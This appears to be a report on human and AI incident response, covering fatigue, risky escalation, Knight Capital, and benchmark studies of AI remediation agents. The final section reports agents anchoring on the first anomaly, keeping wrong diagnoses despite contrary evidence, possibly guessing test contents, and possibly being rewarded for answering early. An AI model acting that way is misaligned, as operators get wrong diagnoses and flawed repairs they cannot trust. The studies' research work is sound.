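In its first account, published the next day, GitLab (2017) described his state as the program kept hanging: "frustration begins to kick in". Earlier that night, he had said he would sign off because it was getting late, around 23:00 his time, but he stayed when the copying problem appeared. He had also taken the snapshot about six hours before the deletion, so his working day had been long. If his local time was an hour ahead of UTC, as the order of events suggests, he deleted the data at about half past midnight.

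InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) put fatigue first in its headline, but GitLab's postmortem never mentions the late hour or tiredness. It works back from the outage through two chains of "why" questions to causes such as a manual procedure that nobody had documented properly and a process that made it too easy to remove a user by mistake.

Neither account includes when he got up that morning or how he had slept that week. Nobody had woken him, so sleep inertia was not involved, and half past midnight is well before the usual low point of the body clock. Long hours awake could still have contributed to the mistake. But the two machines had almost identical names, db1.cluster and db2.cluster, and a rested engineer could have confused them after an hour of frustrating work. GitLab's planned fixes included a command prompt that shows more clearly which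 machine an engineer is using. His quick reaction to the mistake is slight evidence that he had not become insensitive to feedback.

Tiredness explains even less of the damage. GitLab lost about six hours of database changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, because its backups had not been working. The backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the emails that should have warned staff never arrived. Both faults existed before anyone stayed up late, and the same slip would have done far less harm with a working recent backup.

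### Estimating fatigue's share

To say how many outage errors fatigue causes, we would need to know two things: the share p of responses in which the responder is tired, and how many times as often tired responders make errors as rested ones, r. If tiredness is the only relevant difference between the two groups, then:

Share of errors due to fatigue = p(r − 1) / (1 + p(r − 1))

If responders are tired in 30 percent of responses and make errors 1.2 times as often when tired, fatigue accounts for about 6 percent of all errors. If they make errors three times as often when tired, it accounts for about 38 percent. Estimates in medicine vary almost as widely, even though far more data is available there. *Resident duty hours in Canada* cites estimates that fatigue causes between 5 and 36 percent of residents' errors.

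Both numbers are unknown for software, so any percentage given for fatigue's share of outage errors is a guess. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) notes that academics have not studied incident response widely. It draws on 30 incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. There seems to be no count of how many studies of cloud outages record hours awake, but researchers who use public reports can't recover a figure the company never published, and even GitLab's unusually open accounts omit it.

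If reviewers ask about sleep only after a disaster, they will find tired engineers but won't know how many equally tired engineers fixed a similar fault without trouble. Alert logs record when each page went out, so companies could already compare responses at 3 a.m. with responses at 3 p.m. However, fewer colleagues are available at night and the faults may differ, which could also affect the responses. Companies would learn more by asking every responder, after every incident, when she last woke up and how long she had slept.

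## Why do interventions grow riskier as customers and executives press?

The command that deleted GitLab's database followed a series of failed attempts to restart the copying to the second machine. In many outages, responders likewise start with small repairs that they can easily undo, then try broader and more dangerous ones as the outage drags on and more people ask when it will end. The extra danger is sometimes worth accepting, but at other times responders accept it because of what they have already lost or because pressure has distorted their idea of what is at stake.

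### From a cautious step to break-glass access

Suppose an online shop's checkout starts failing at 9 a.m. The engineer on call thinks the checkout program is in a bad state, so she restarts it on one of its 40 servers, but nothing changes. By 9:20 the support team has hundreds of complaints and unprocessed orders are piling up. She considers restarting all 40 servers at once, which would cut off the customers who can still pay. If that fails, she could move the checkout to a backup site, but this might lose the latest orders. The company normally requires a second engineer to review such a move. Nobody is free, but her emergency "break-glass" access lets her go ahead without the review.

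Each of these steps can be reasonable. If a backlog is growing, a minute of waiting may really cost more at 9:40 than it did at 9:05, and by then she has used up the cautious options. But a failed repair is also evidence about the diagnosis, which is easy to forget when a stronger version of the same repair is available. Say she was 60 percent sure of her diagnosis, and that restarting one server would have helped 70 percent of the time if she was right and never if she was wrong. After the failure, the probability that she is right is:

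0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.31

Restarting all 40 servers is therefore riskier than the first restart, and her reason for doing it is only about half as strong.

Engineers need break-glass access, which lets them skip normal approval in an emergency, because the approvers may be asleep or the approval system may itself be down. But a review is most useful when a change is broad and the team is unsure of the cause, and that is often when the team feels least able to wait for one. Nobody appears to have counted how often pressure during outages leads engineers to bypass safeguards, or how often this does harm.

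### When a risky repair is worth it

We can judge whether a risky repair makes sense by comparing expected costs. Suppose a careful repair would take 40 minutes, while a restart would end the outage in 5 minutes but has a 10 percent chance of damaging data that would cost $140,000 to fix. The expected cost of the damage is 0.1 × $140,000 = $14,000.

| Cost of the outage per minute | Expected cost of the careful repair | Expected cost of the restart |
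|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4,000 | $14,500 |
| $400 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| $1,000 | $40,000 | $19,000 |

The restart is a bad choice at $100 a minute and a good one at $1,000. With c for the cost per minute, m for the minutes saved, p for the chance of harm and H for the cost of that harm, the restart is worth it if:

c × m > p × H

Pressure can distort the team's estimates of several of these numbers. Suppose the outage costs $200 a minute, so the careful repair is better by $7,000. If angry messages lead the team to think it costs $1,000 a minute, they will choose the restart. They will also choose it if they know the true cost but think the chance of damage is 2 percent, because they will then expect only $2,800 of harm.

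Smaller mistakes can together have the same effect. If the team thinks the outage costs $300 a minute, they will still choose the careful repair, since the restart would save only $10,500. They will also choose it if they have the cost right but put the chance of damage at 6 percent, since the restart would save $7,000 and risk $8,400. But if they make both mistakes, they will choose the restart, since it seems to save $10,500 and risk $8,400.

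The same comparison applies to skipping a review. If a ten-minute review would lower the chance of damage from 10 to 4 percent, it would save $8,400 on average. The review is worth the wait if the outage costs less than $840 a minute. Above that, skipping the review can be right, though a company could also make reviews faster.

The inequality helps distinguish justified escalation from escalation driven by earlier investment. A riskier repair may become worthwhile because traffic has doubled, because the careful repair will take three hours instead of 40 minutes, or because a new backup has reduced the possible harm. The 90 minutes the team has already lost aren't in the inequality. Earlier work matters only if it changes what remains to be done, for example because a repair is nearly finished. The team can check its decision by asking whether a newly arrived engineer who knew everything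 the team knows would make the same choice.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. The idea became well known through a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, in which students played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product programmes would receive $10 million, while others read that someone else had made the choice. They then saw results for the next five years. Half saw that the chosen programme had done badly and the other had done well, while the rest saw the opposite. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two programmes.

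*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that participants who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8 percent of the new money (about $13 million) into their original programme if it had done badly, and 46.0 percent (about $9 million) if it had done well. The difference was smaller among participants who were not responsible for the first choice.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that this does not show that anyone decided badly. The right choice depended on the future return from each programme, which the participants did not have enough information to estimate, so either choice could be reasonable.

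The result has also been hard to repeat. Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. In five of seven comparisons, involving 365 people in total, participants reinvested less after bad results than after good ones. In the first, for example, they reinvested 57.8 percent after bad results and 58.8 percent after good ones. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), translated Staw's original case into Polish and also tested 365 people. Participants put more money into the successful programme, whether or not they had made the first choice. Staw had asked people who made the first choice to justify it in writing, which might have made them more committed to it, but the Polish study did not.

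Other replication attempts had less negative results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which followed a plan registered in advance, found partial support for Staw's result.

There is better evidence for the sunk-cost effect, a broader tendency to continue with something after spending money, time or effort on it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 measurements from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of the effect. It was stronger in younger people, and familiarity with economic decisions did not reliably protect against it. But many of the studies were about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. An outage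 is more like an unfinished project, which needs further investment before it pays off. In studies of such projects, the sunk-cost effect can be confused with people continuing because they are close to finishing, which can be sensible.

I therefore think it is reasonable to expect past effort to influence responders, but not to assume that people generally invest more after failure than after success. Most of these experiments involve imaginary budgets, and participants in Staw's case could take as long as they liked, so we can learn little from them about how strong the effect is when an engineer has minutes to decide.

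Suppose an engineer has spent three hours rebuilding a damaged database and expects to need another hour. A colleague points out that they could restore a backup in 20 minutes and lose almost nothing. The engineer shows escalation of commitment if he continues so that the three hours won't have been wasted. Continuing because he doubts that the backup works is different, even if he is wrong, because he is considering what will happen next rather than the time he has already spent.

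He may also simply prefer the rebuild. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argue in *Preference-based escalation* that preferences explain why people who choose a course of action stick with it more than people who are assigned it. Those who chose it usually liked it best, while those assigned it include some who would have preferred the alternative. On this account, handing the decision to a colleague would help only if she did not also favour the rebuild.

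### Plan continuation and the appeal of a gamble

Pilots face a related problem. Suppose a crew plans to land at an airport with a storm some distance away. During the approach the storm moves closer, the wind strengthens and the rain gets heavier. Each change is small, and the crew is busy with the landing. They would not have started the approach in these conditions, but they never get a clear signal to abandon it. Carrying on in this way is called plan continuation. *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, a later handbook by Sidney Dekker, lists it separately from cognitive fixation in the chapter *So What Went Wrong?*.

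The crew may understand the weather but mistakenly keep a plan that no longer suits it. Similarly, an outage team might decide at 5 a.m. to move all traffic to a backup site, which can handle the load at that hour. The preparations take until 8, when three times as many customers are online. If nobody checks the backup site's capacity again, the move could bring down both sites, even though the diagnosis was right and the plan was good when the team made it.

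Responders may also take more risk because every option looks like a loss. Roth and colleagues explain the sunk-cost effect partly through prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, each additional loss hurts less than the one before. For example, suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size in thousands of dollars.

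Suppose a team can choose between a safe repair that will certainly cost $64,000 and a risky one with an even chance of costing nothing or $144,000. The risky repair costs $72,000 on average, which is $8,000 more than the safe one. But if the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in thousands of dollars, the certain loss has a pain of √64 = 8, while the gamble has an average pain of (0 + √144) / 2 = 6. The team therefore prefers the risky repair despite its higher average cost.

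Earlier losses can make further risk even easier to accept. By the same square-root rule, an initial loss of $44,000 causes 6.6 units of pain, but losing another $44,000 after a loss of $100,000 raises the pain only from 10 to 12. This would make a dangerous repair more tempting late in an outage, even if it could do just as much damage as at the start. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted such a curve to responders' choices.

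The theory also predicts that people will gamble to get back to where they started. Engineers can't win back lost minutes, but availability targets may tempt them in a similar way. A company that promises 99.99 percent availability can be down for only about 4.3 minutes in a 30-day month. Three minutes into an outage, a team might try a dangerous shortcut to stay within the limit. If missing the target would mean paying customers a large sum, the gamble might even be in the company's financial interest, although customers would bear some of the risk to their data.

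From outside, these patterns can look much like fixation on a diagnosis, because in each case people persist with something that isn't working or take a risk that seems hard to explain. They differ in what the responder gets wrong:

| Pattern | What the responder misjudges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | The cause of the outage | Blaming the database although its measurements are normal |
| Plan continuation | Whether the plan still suits the conditions | Moving traffic to a backup site that can no longer handle it |
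| Escalation of commitment | Which costs should affect the decision | Continuing a rebuild because it has already taken three hours |
| Gambling to avoid a loss | Whether a risk is better than a certain loss | Trying an unsafe shortcut instead of accepting a longer outage |

An engineer who knows what is wrong can still make any of the last three mistakes. More evidence about the cause would help a fixated engineer, but not one who has the right diagnosis and can't bear to abandon a rebuild.

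### The cost of more people

Pressure from customers and executives also uses up responders' time. Laura Maguire, then a researcher at Ohio State University, spent three years studying how engineers coordinate during outages. *The Secret Lives of SREs* (Maguire, 2020) draws on 62 cases in four organisations, ranging from minor disruptions to outages that could have destroyed a company.

Her earlier article in ACM Queue describes how quickly people gather during an outage. One outage began at 9:22 a.m., when a user asked whether others were seeing errors. A minute later, five responders were looking at logs and dashboards. In less than seven minutes, they had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes there were ten responders, and they had also contacted users in a community channel of 4,700 people and asked the support teams of three other services for help.

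In the first few minutes, 40 users out of a community of more than 77,000 confirmed that they had the problem too. Such messages are good evidence that something is wrong but poor evidence of how many people it affects. A team that estimates the cost per minute from how upset people sound could easily get it wrong.

Bringing in even one useful colleague takes several steps. Someone has to work out which skills are missing and who has them, reach that person and wait for a reply. The newcomer then needs access to the right tools and an explanation of what the team has found and tried. Chat channels record much of this, but a newcomer has to scroll through many messages to find which ideas are still under consideration. So newcomers often ask for a briefing, which interrupts the engineers who know most about the fault.

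If ten people join during a one-hour outage and each takes three minutes of the lead engineer's time, she loses half an hour. A three-minute briefing is well worth it for an expert who shortens the outage by 20 minutes, but an executive who wants an update takes just as long and may contribute nothing to the diagnosis. Maguire describes senior executives asking for more details or demanding that engineers restore the service, while support staff look for something to tell customers.

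Engineers often respond by moving to a private channel where they can work without interruption. This protects their concentration, but everyone else loses track of what they are doing. Reviews after an outage tend to treat these side channels as rule-breaking, whereas Maguire sees them as a sensible way to cope when coordination takes too much effort. Putting one person in charge of coordination does not always solve the problem, because that person can become a bottleneck when events move quickly.

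Extra people can help without being a burden. At NASA's mission control for the space shuttle, off-duty staff could join during an emergency and catch up without taking much of their colleagues' attention, partly because they could listen in on the controllers' conversations. They could then offer a fresh view if someone needed it.

Interruptions plausibly lead responders to choose riskier repairs, because an engineer who keeps stopping to answer questions has less time to test a diagnosis or check what a repair might damage. Maguire's cases show where responders' time and attention go, but they do not establish this link. Measuring the size of any effect would require comparing similar outages with more and fewer observers.

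### What executives can contribute

Executives also influence an outage long before it begins. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) distinguishes people at the "sharp end", such as pilots and anaesthetists, from those at the "blunt end", such as managers and designers. People at the blunt end decide how much training and help sharp-end workers get, and they shape the conflicts between goals that those workers face. An engineer who skips a review to save five minutes may be responding to years of praise for quick recoveries.

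During an outage, executives can authorise sacrifices that engineers cannot. An executive can take a whole product offline, give up the last ten minutes of orders or pay compensation to customers who can't use the service. An engineer who did any of this without permission might lose her job, so she may choose a riskier repair that keeps everything running. Maguire and Nash studied such decisions in *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines* (2024) because they thought the industry understood them poorly. They write that engineers resolve incidents, but senior managers also take an active part in the trade-offs during major ones, such as when a company may lose customer data.

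Executives may also know more than engineers about some of the numbers in the expected-cost comparison. They can often say what an hour of downtime would cost the business and how bad it would be to lose certain data. Engineers can better estimate how long each repair will take and how likely it is to do harm, so a good comparison needs both groups.

This helps us tell helpful pressure from harmful pressure. An executive who tells the team that a hospital is about to lose access to patient records gives them a good reason to accept more risk. One who tells them that recent orders are expendable but payment records are not makes the choice easier. One who asks every five minutes why the service is still down tells them nothing about what to do, but the team may reasonably conclude that their careers depend on a quick result.

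It is unclear how much that last worry affects people's choices. One proposed remedy for escalation is to judge people by how they make a decision instead of by its result. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tried to replicate research on this idea, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and did not find the original effects. Executives may have better reasons to judge engineers by their reasoning, such as fairness, but the evidence that this prevents escalation is weak.

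### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and eventually lost more than $460 million. After investigating, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which describes the original fault and an attempted repair that spread it.

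Knight's SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

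In late July 2012, a technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require anyone to check the work. When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., those seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

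Staff had missed an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened.

Knight's technology team looked for the problem while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, so a fault that had affected one server could now affect all eight.

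A rollback is normally one of the safest repairs, and the team was partly right, because the release had triggered the fault. But customers' orders still carried the flag, which had a different meaning in the old code. A rollback is safe only if the earlier version can handle the system's current inputs.

The SEC's account gives no sign that executives pressed the engineers, that anyone bypassed a safeguard to make the repair, or that the team persisted because of earlier effort. Knight is therefore a poor example of escalation of commitment, but it shows clearly how an ordinary repair can make an outage much worse when people do not understand the cause.

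At Knight, the more drastic action, disconnecting SMARS, would probably have been safer. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting SMARS would have interrupted some of that business. But the fault lost the firm an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, disconnecting 30 minutes sooner would have saved about $307 million.

The calculation was much harder to make that morning. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one of Knight's accounts but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that would stop trading. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, and it lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. Staff could easily have underestimated how much money Knight was losing each minute, which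 would have made them too slow to accept a costly interruption.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. It had found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such a rule, an engineer could have stopped the orders at 9:35 without first finding the cause or getting an executive to approve the interruption.

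## Do AI remediation agents fixate on a wrong cause?

Knight's engineers misunderstood what their release had done, and their repair spread the fault. An AI remediation agent can make a similar mistake without being tired or worried about its job. Recent tests show agents settling on the first plausible cause they find. It is less clear whether they keep to that cause despite contrary evidence, as Rudolph's fixated residents did, or stop investigating before they find any.

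### Ninety failures on a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on a benchmark, or standard set of problems, made up of 90 system failures. It runs small online services, such as a hotel-booking site and a social network, and deliberately breaks them. The faults include wrong network ports, missing settings and failing disks, and some problems combine two faults.

The agent can read logs and measurements and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and reports when it has finished. It has 30 minutes, and nobody tells it whether its diagnosis was right.

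Software checks the repair by testing whether the fault has gone and the service is healthy. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it reaches. The diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. Its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A diagnosis that names only one of two causes can fail, so some of the diagnoses counted as wrong below were half right.

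The researchers tested Stratus, a research agent built for this kind of work, with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. They also tested two general coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with unrelated disturbances. The benchmark introduced two disturbances every five minutes, such as a restart of an unrelated program or a slow network link, and each lasted two minutes.

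| Agent and model | Disturbances | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Repair rate after a correct diagnosis | Repair rate after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89% | 62% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 51.5% | 61.1% | 77% | 44% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | No | 40.4% | 40.4% | 68% | 22% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 38.1% | 41.9% | 70% | 25% |
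| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72.6% | 75.6% | 84% | 54% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 62.6% | 76.3% | 86% | 60% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | No | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | Yes | 59.3% | 61.9% | 78% | 39% |

Disturbances lowered the rate of correct diagnosis by 10 or 11 percentage points for three of the combinations. The drop for Stratus with Kimi K2.5 was 2.3 points, or about six runs out of 270, which could easily be chance. Disturbances affected repair less. Only Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 got clearly worse at it, and the others changed by less than two points.

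Disturbances make the evidence worse for anyone, so a lower rate of correct diagnosis isn't enough to show fixation. The researchers read the records of the agents' actions to find out what had gone wrong.

### Taking the first plausible anomaly

All the agents followed what Clark and colleagues call a greedy approach. They "always treat the first plausible anomaly as the target failure", even when it is a passing disturbance or a harmless feature of the system. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but set it aside because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

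In one problem, the program that builds an online shop's web pages was missing a setting. Stratus blamed a different program's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the tool that records the path of each request. Neither agent inspected the faulty program in any of its runs. When an agent blamed the memory limit, it then raised the limit, which did not fix the missing setting.

Another problem slowed a service by making its programs clear out unused memory far too often. One agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two programs, although the second program handled its requests in microseconds. It concluded that someone had added an artificial delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction, and it tried to remove a network rule that did not exist without ever checking the memory setting. Testers often use such rules to simulate slow networks, so the agent may have been guessing what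 a test would contain.

Agents probably don't "always" accept the first anomaly they meet. If they did, and a disturbance was as easy to meet as the real fault, a single disturbance would halve their rate of correct diagnosis. Claude Code's rate fell by only about a seventh. Either the agents could partly tell the disturbance from the fault, or many of the disturbances were easy to miss. Clark and colleagues don't report how many runs ended with the agent accepting the first anomaly it met.

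The greedy approach also works well when only one thing is wrong, because the first anomaly is then usually the fault or a symptom of it. A test with one fault in an otherwise quiet system would therefore hardly reveal the approach's weakness, and production systems are rarely that quiet.

### The Valkey password

In these examples the agents mostly failed to look in the right place. The best example of an agent keeping its diagnosis after seeing contrary evidence comes from a problem involving Valkey, an in-memory database.

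The benchmark set an invalid password on the running database. A program that depended on the database could no longer log in, so it crashed. The agents saw the crash and the low memory limits on the containers (the isolated environments in which such programs run), and often concluded that the program had run out of memory.

They had also seen a basic check show that the database was accepting network connections, while the program's own attempt to connect failed. A shortage of memory does not explain this difference well, but a rejected password does, because the database accepts a network connection before it checks the password.

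In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times as a possible cause, but still settled on memory. This closely resembles Rudolph's fixated residents, who considered alternatives but kept going back to their favourite. It also meets this report's definition of fixation, since the contrary evidence was already in the agent's context. The missing setting in the online shop is a weaker example, because the agent would have had to go and look for the evidence. The *Royal Majesty* case raised the same difficulty.

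### How often agents recover

After submitting a wrong diagnosis, agents still repaired the system 22 to 62 percent of the time, as the last column of the table shows. In the quiet system, about a sixth to a third of all successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

But the figure counts all successful repairs, including those where the agent never corrected its diagnosis. Clark and colleagues saw agents recover from a wrong diagnosis in two ways. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. At other times it matched a symptom to a common remedy and fixed the fault without understanding it. A restart, for example, can clear a problem even if the agent is wrong about the cause. The researchers do not report how many repairs happened each way, so we can't tell how often the agents revised their beliefs.

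Repair was 25 to 46 points less likely after a wrong diagnosis than after a correct one, but some of that gap must come from problems that are hard both to diagnose and to repair. A similar effect may explain why Claude Code recovered slightly more often with disturbances than without. Disturbances probably caused it to misdiagnose some easier problems, which were also easier to fix.

Stratus can undo a failed repair and try another. In the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also ran more commands to inspect the system during repair after a wrong diagnosis, about 66 compared with 17. Stratus was therefore responding to failure, although some of the extra attempts may have repeated the same idea.

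With disturbances, the difference almost vanished. The same agent averaged 1.55 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 1.61 after a wrong one. One possible reason is that the disturbances stop by themselves after two minutes. An agent that has attempted a repair sees the anomaly disappear and may conclude that the repair worked, much like the on-call engineer who goes back to bed during a brief recovery.

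Running out of time could also explain the drop from 3.82 to 1.61. Clark and colleagues found that this agent often timed out when there were disturbances, so it may have had no chance to make more attempts. They attributed the timeouts to extra investigation, but after a wrong diagnosis the agent ran only about 22 inspection commands during repair, a third as many as in the quiet system. The drop is weak evidence that disturbances make agents fixate more, because there is no separate count for runs that finished on time.

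The choice of model also seems to matter. With Kimi K2.5, Stratus had the same ability to undo and retry, but it made almost the same number of attempts whether its diagnosis was right (1.79) or wrong (1.90), even in the quiet system. This combination had the lowest recovery rate in the table.

### Anchoring and failure to update in 48,000 runs

A much larger study, *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), counted reasoning errors directly. It ran 48,000 diagnoses of simulated failures. The agents received a list of alerts and could look up how the parts of the system were connected. They had to submit three possible causes in order of likelihood, but they did not repair anything.

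The researchers first read samples of the agents' reasoning and drew up a list of 16 common errors. GPT-5 then acted as a judge and looked for those errors in 3,073 of the runs. When two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgments, agreement was high. Two of the errors on the list correspond to parts of fixation:

- Anchoring means that the agent commits early to one hypothesis and neglects others. The judge marked it when the agent had the chance to explore but considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives. For example, an agent might go straight to high memory use although some alerts pointed to the network or a disk.
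- Failure to update belief means that the agent does not withdraw a claim after later evidence contradicts it. For example, it might claim that a data store had been discarding data, receive a result showing that the store was normal, and repeat the claim in its final answer.

The second error is very close to fixation as this report defines it. An agent can commit the first without ever meeting contrary evidence.

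Both errors were among the clearest predictors of a wrong answer. An agent that made either one was at least 15 percentage points less likely to identify the cause correctly, a relative drop of at least 45 percent. For example, if agents that did not anchor were right 35 percent of the time, agents that did would be right at most 19 percent of the time.

This doesn't show that anchoring caused the wrong answers. A confusing failure might make an agent both more likely to fixate on one explanation and more likely to be wrong. Differences between models could also explain the correlation, because anchoring and similar errors were more common in Llama 3.2, the weakest model, than in the more accurate Qwen models. To test whether anchoring causes wrong answers, researchers would have to make the same model consider more alternatives on the same failures and see whether its accuracy improved.

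Hindsight may also have affected the judge. Its instructions treat the true cause as background and rule out marking an error merely because the agent disagreed with that cause, which implies that the judge was given the answer. Dekker's warning about human investigators applies here, because a judge with the answer may more easily recognise a neglected alternative when the agent was wrong. A second judge without the answer could show how much this matters.

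The six models were also small or old by current standards. All were open models that companies can run on their own machines, such as Llama 3.3, Command R+ and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. The best model put the correct cause and location first in only 31 percent of cases on the easier set of failures, and in under 4 percent on the harder one. The study is good evidence that language models can anchor and fail to update, but weak evidence of how often current agents do so.

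### Stable errors and chance errors

Researchers can rerun an agent on the same outage without any memory of its first attempt, which they can't do with an engineer. If the agent gives the same wrong answer every time, something about the model or its tools probably causes the error. If the answer changes from run to run, chance plays a large part.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability gap in agents that follow the ordinary cycle of reasoning, querying and reading the result. This gap is the share of problems that an agent gets right in at least one run, minus the share it gets right in most runs. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest gap, at 14 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest, at 32.

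Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in that test, solved 89 percent of the problems at least once, 74 percent in most runs and 51 percent in every run. With three runs per problem, this means it never solved about 11 percent of the problems, solved 15 percent once and solved 23 percent twice. In 300 runs on 100 such problems, it would give 86 wrong diagnoses: 33 on problems it never solved, 30 on those it solved once and 23 on those it solved twice. About 62 percent of the wrong diagnoses (53 of 86) would therefore be on problems that it solved in another run, so most of its errors were not inevitable.

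GPT-5.1 did much worse with the same kind of agent. It solved only about 23 percent of the problems at least once, and 9 percent in most runs. By the same reasoning, at least 85 percent of its wrong diagnoses were on problems it never solved. Some of those failures could still be bad luck, because an agent with a 30 percent chance of solving a problem fails three times in a row about 34 percent of the time. The scores also don't show whether an agent made the same wrong diagnosis on each run or a different one.

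Variation between runs doesn't rule out fixation within a run. An agent might see a memory warning first in one run and a network error first in another, and each time stick with whichever it saw first as the cause. Its diagnoses would then look random to someone who compared only the final answers.

Jha and colleagues found evidence that agents fixate on a wrong cause. They reordered the agent's investigation so that it followed paths from the symptoms towards the true cause, but gave it no new information. The share of problems that agents solved in most runs rose by 14 to 70 percent, depending on the model. The order would not matter if agents weighed all the evidence equally. The researchers conclude that early wrong beliefs persist as new evidence comes in.

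But this reordering needed someone who already knew the answer. It also led the agents to relevant evidence sooner, which could have helped even an agent with no tendency to fixate. The same researchers found that when agents missed evidence, it was usually because they had never fetched it, and rarely because they had it and ignored it.

Other studies also find agents stopping too soon. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes some that chose a cause after inspecting one abnormal part of the system, without checking other explanations, but it does not estimate how common this was. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent and found that in 57 of them the agent had stopped before reaching the true cause. In most of the others, it listed the true cause but ranked it too low. Stopping early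 therefore looks more common than the Valkey kind of error, in which an agent keeps its diagnosis even with contrary evidence in its context.

### Why might a language model fixate?

In Morrison and colleagues' model of fixation, a doctor's growing confidence leads her to give less weight to new evidence. A language model could also come to give new evidence less weight, but for different reasons.

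An agent may fixate on a wrong cause because it treats its own earlier statements, which stay in its context, as evidence. Suppose the evidence favours a memory fault by 3 to 1, so the agent writes that the cause is low memory. That sentence adds no new information, but if the agent later treats it as an independent report that favours memory by 4 to 1, its odds rise to 12 to 1. If a new result then favours a password fault by 6 to 1, the agent should switch to the password fault, which is now favoured by 2 to 1, but it stays with memory because its inflated odds still favour memory by 2 to 1.

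Clark and colleagues describe behaviour consistent with fixation. Once an agent had written down a cause, it interpreted later evidence as support for it and did not produce competing hypotheses. Their test may encourage this, because the agent has to submit a diagnosis before it starts the repair. They did not test agents without that step.

Training might also reward an agent for answering early. Developers often train models on tasks where a correct final answer earns a reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong or late answer earns nothing, and the agent's current diagnosis has a 60 percent chance of being right. Investigating further would raise that to 75 percent, but with a 25 percent chance of running out of time. Answering now earns 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 from investigating further.

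If a wrong answer loses 1 point, continuing becomes the better choice, worth 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.375 compared with 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for answering now. A wrong repair does harm in a real outage, so an agent trained without a penalty for wrong answers could learn to stop too soon. This is still a hypothesis for remediation agents, because none of these studies varied how the models were trained.

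Some of what looks like fixation may be a lack of knowledge. One SREGym problem simulated a failing disk, which caused databases to crash with errors when they tried to read files. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each tried it three times in the quiet system, and none came close to the right diagnosis. They blamed dropped connections, heavy use or the application's handling of errors. None suggested examining the disk, a standard step for an engineer who sees such errors. Perhaps the agents never connected these errors with faulty hardware, though an observer could call their behavior "everything but this" fixation. The models may well have read about failing disks in training, in which case they had the knowledge but didn't use it.

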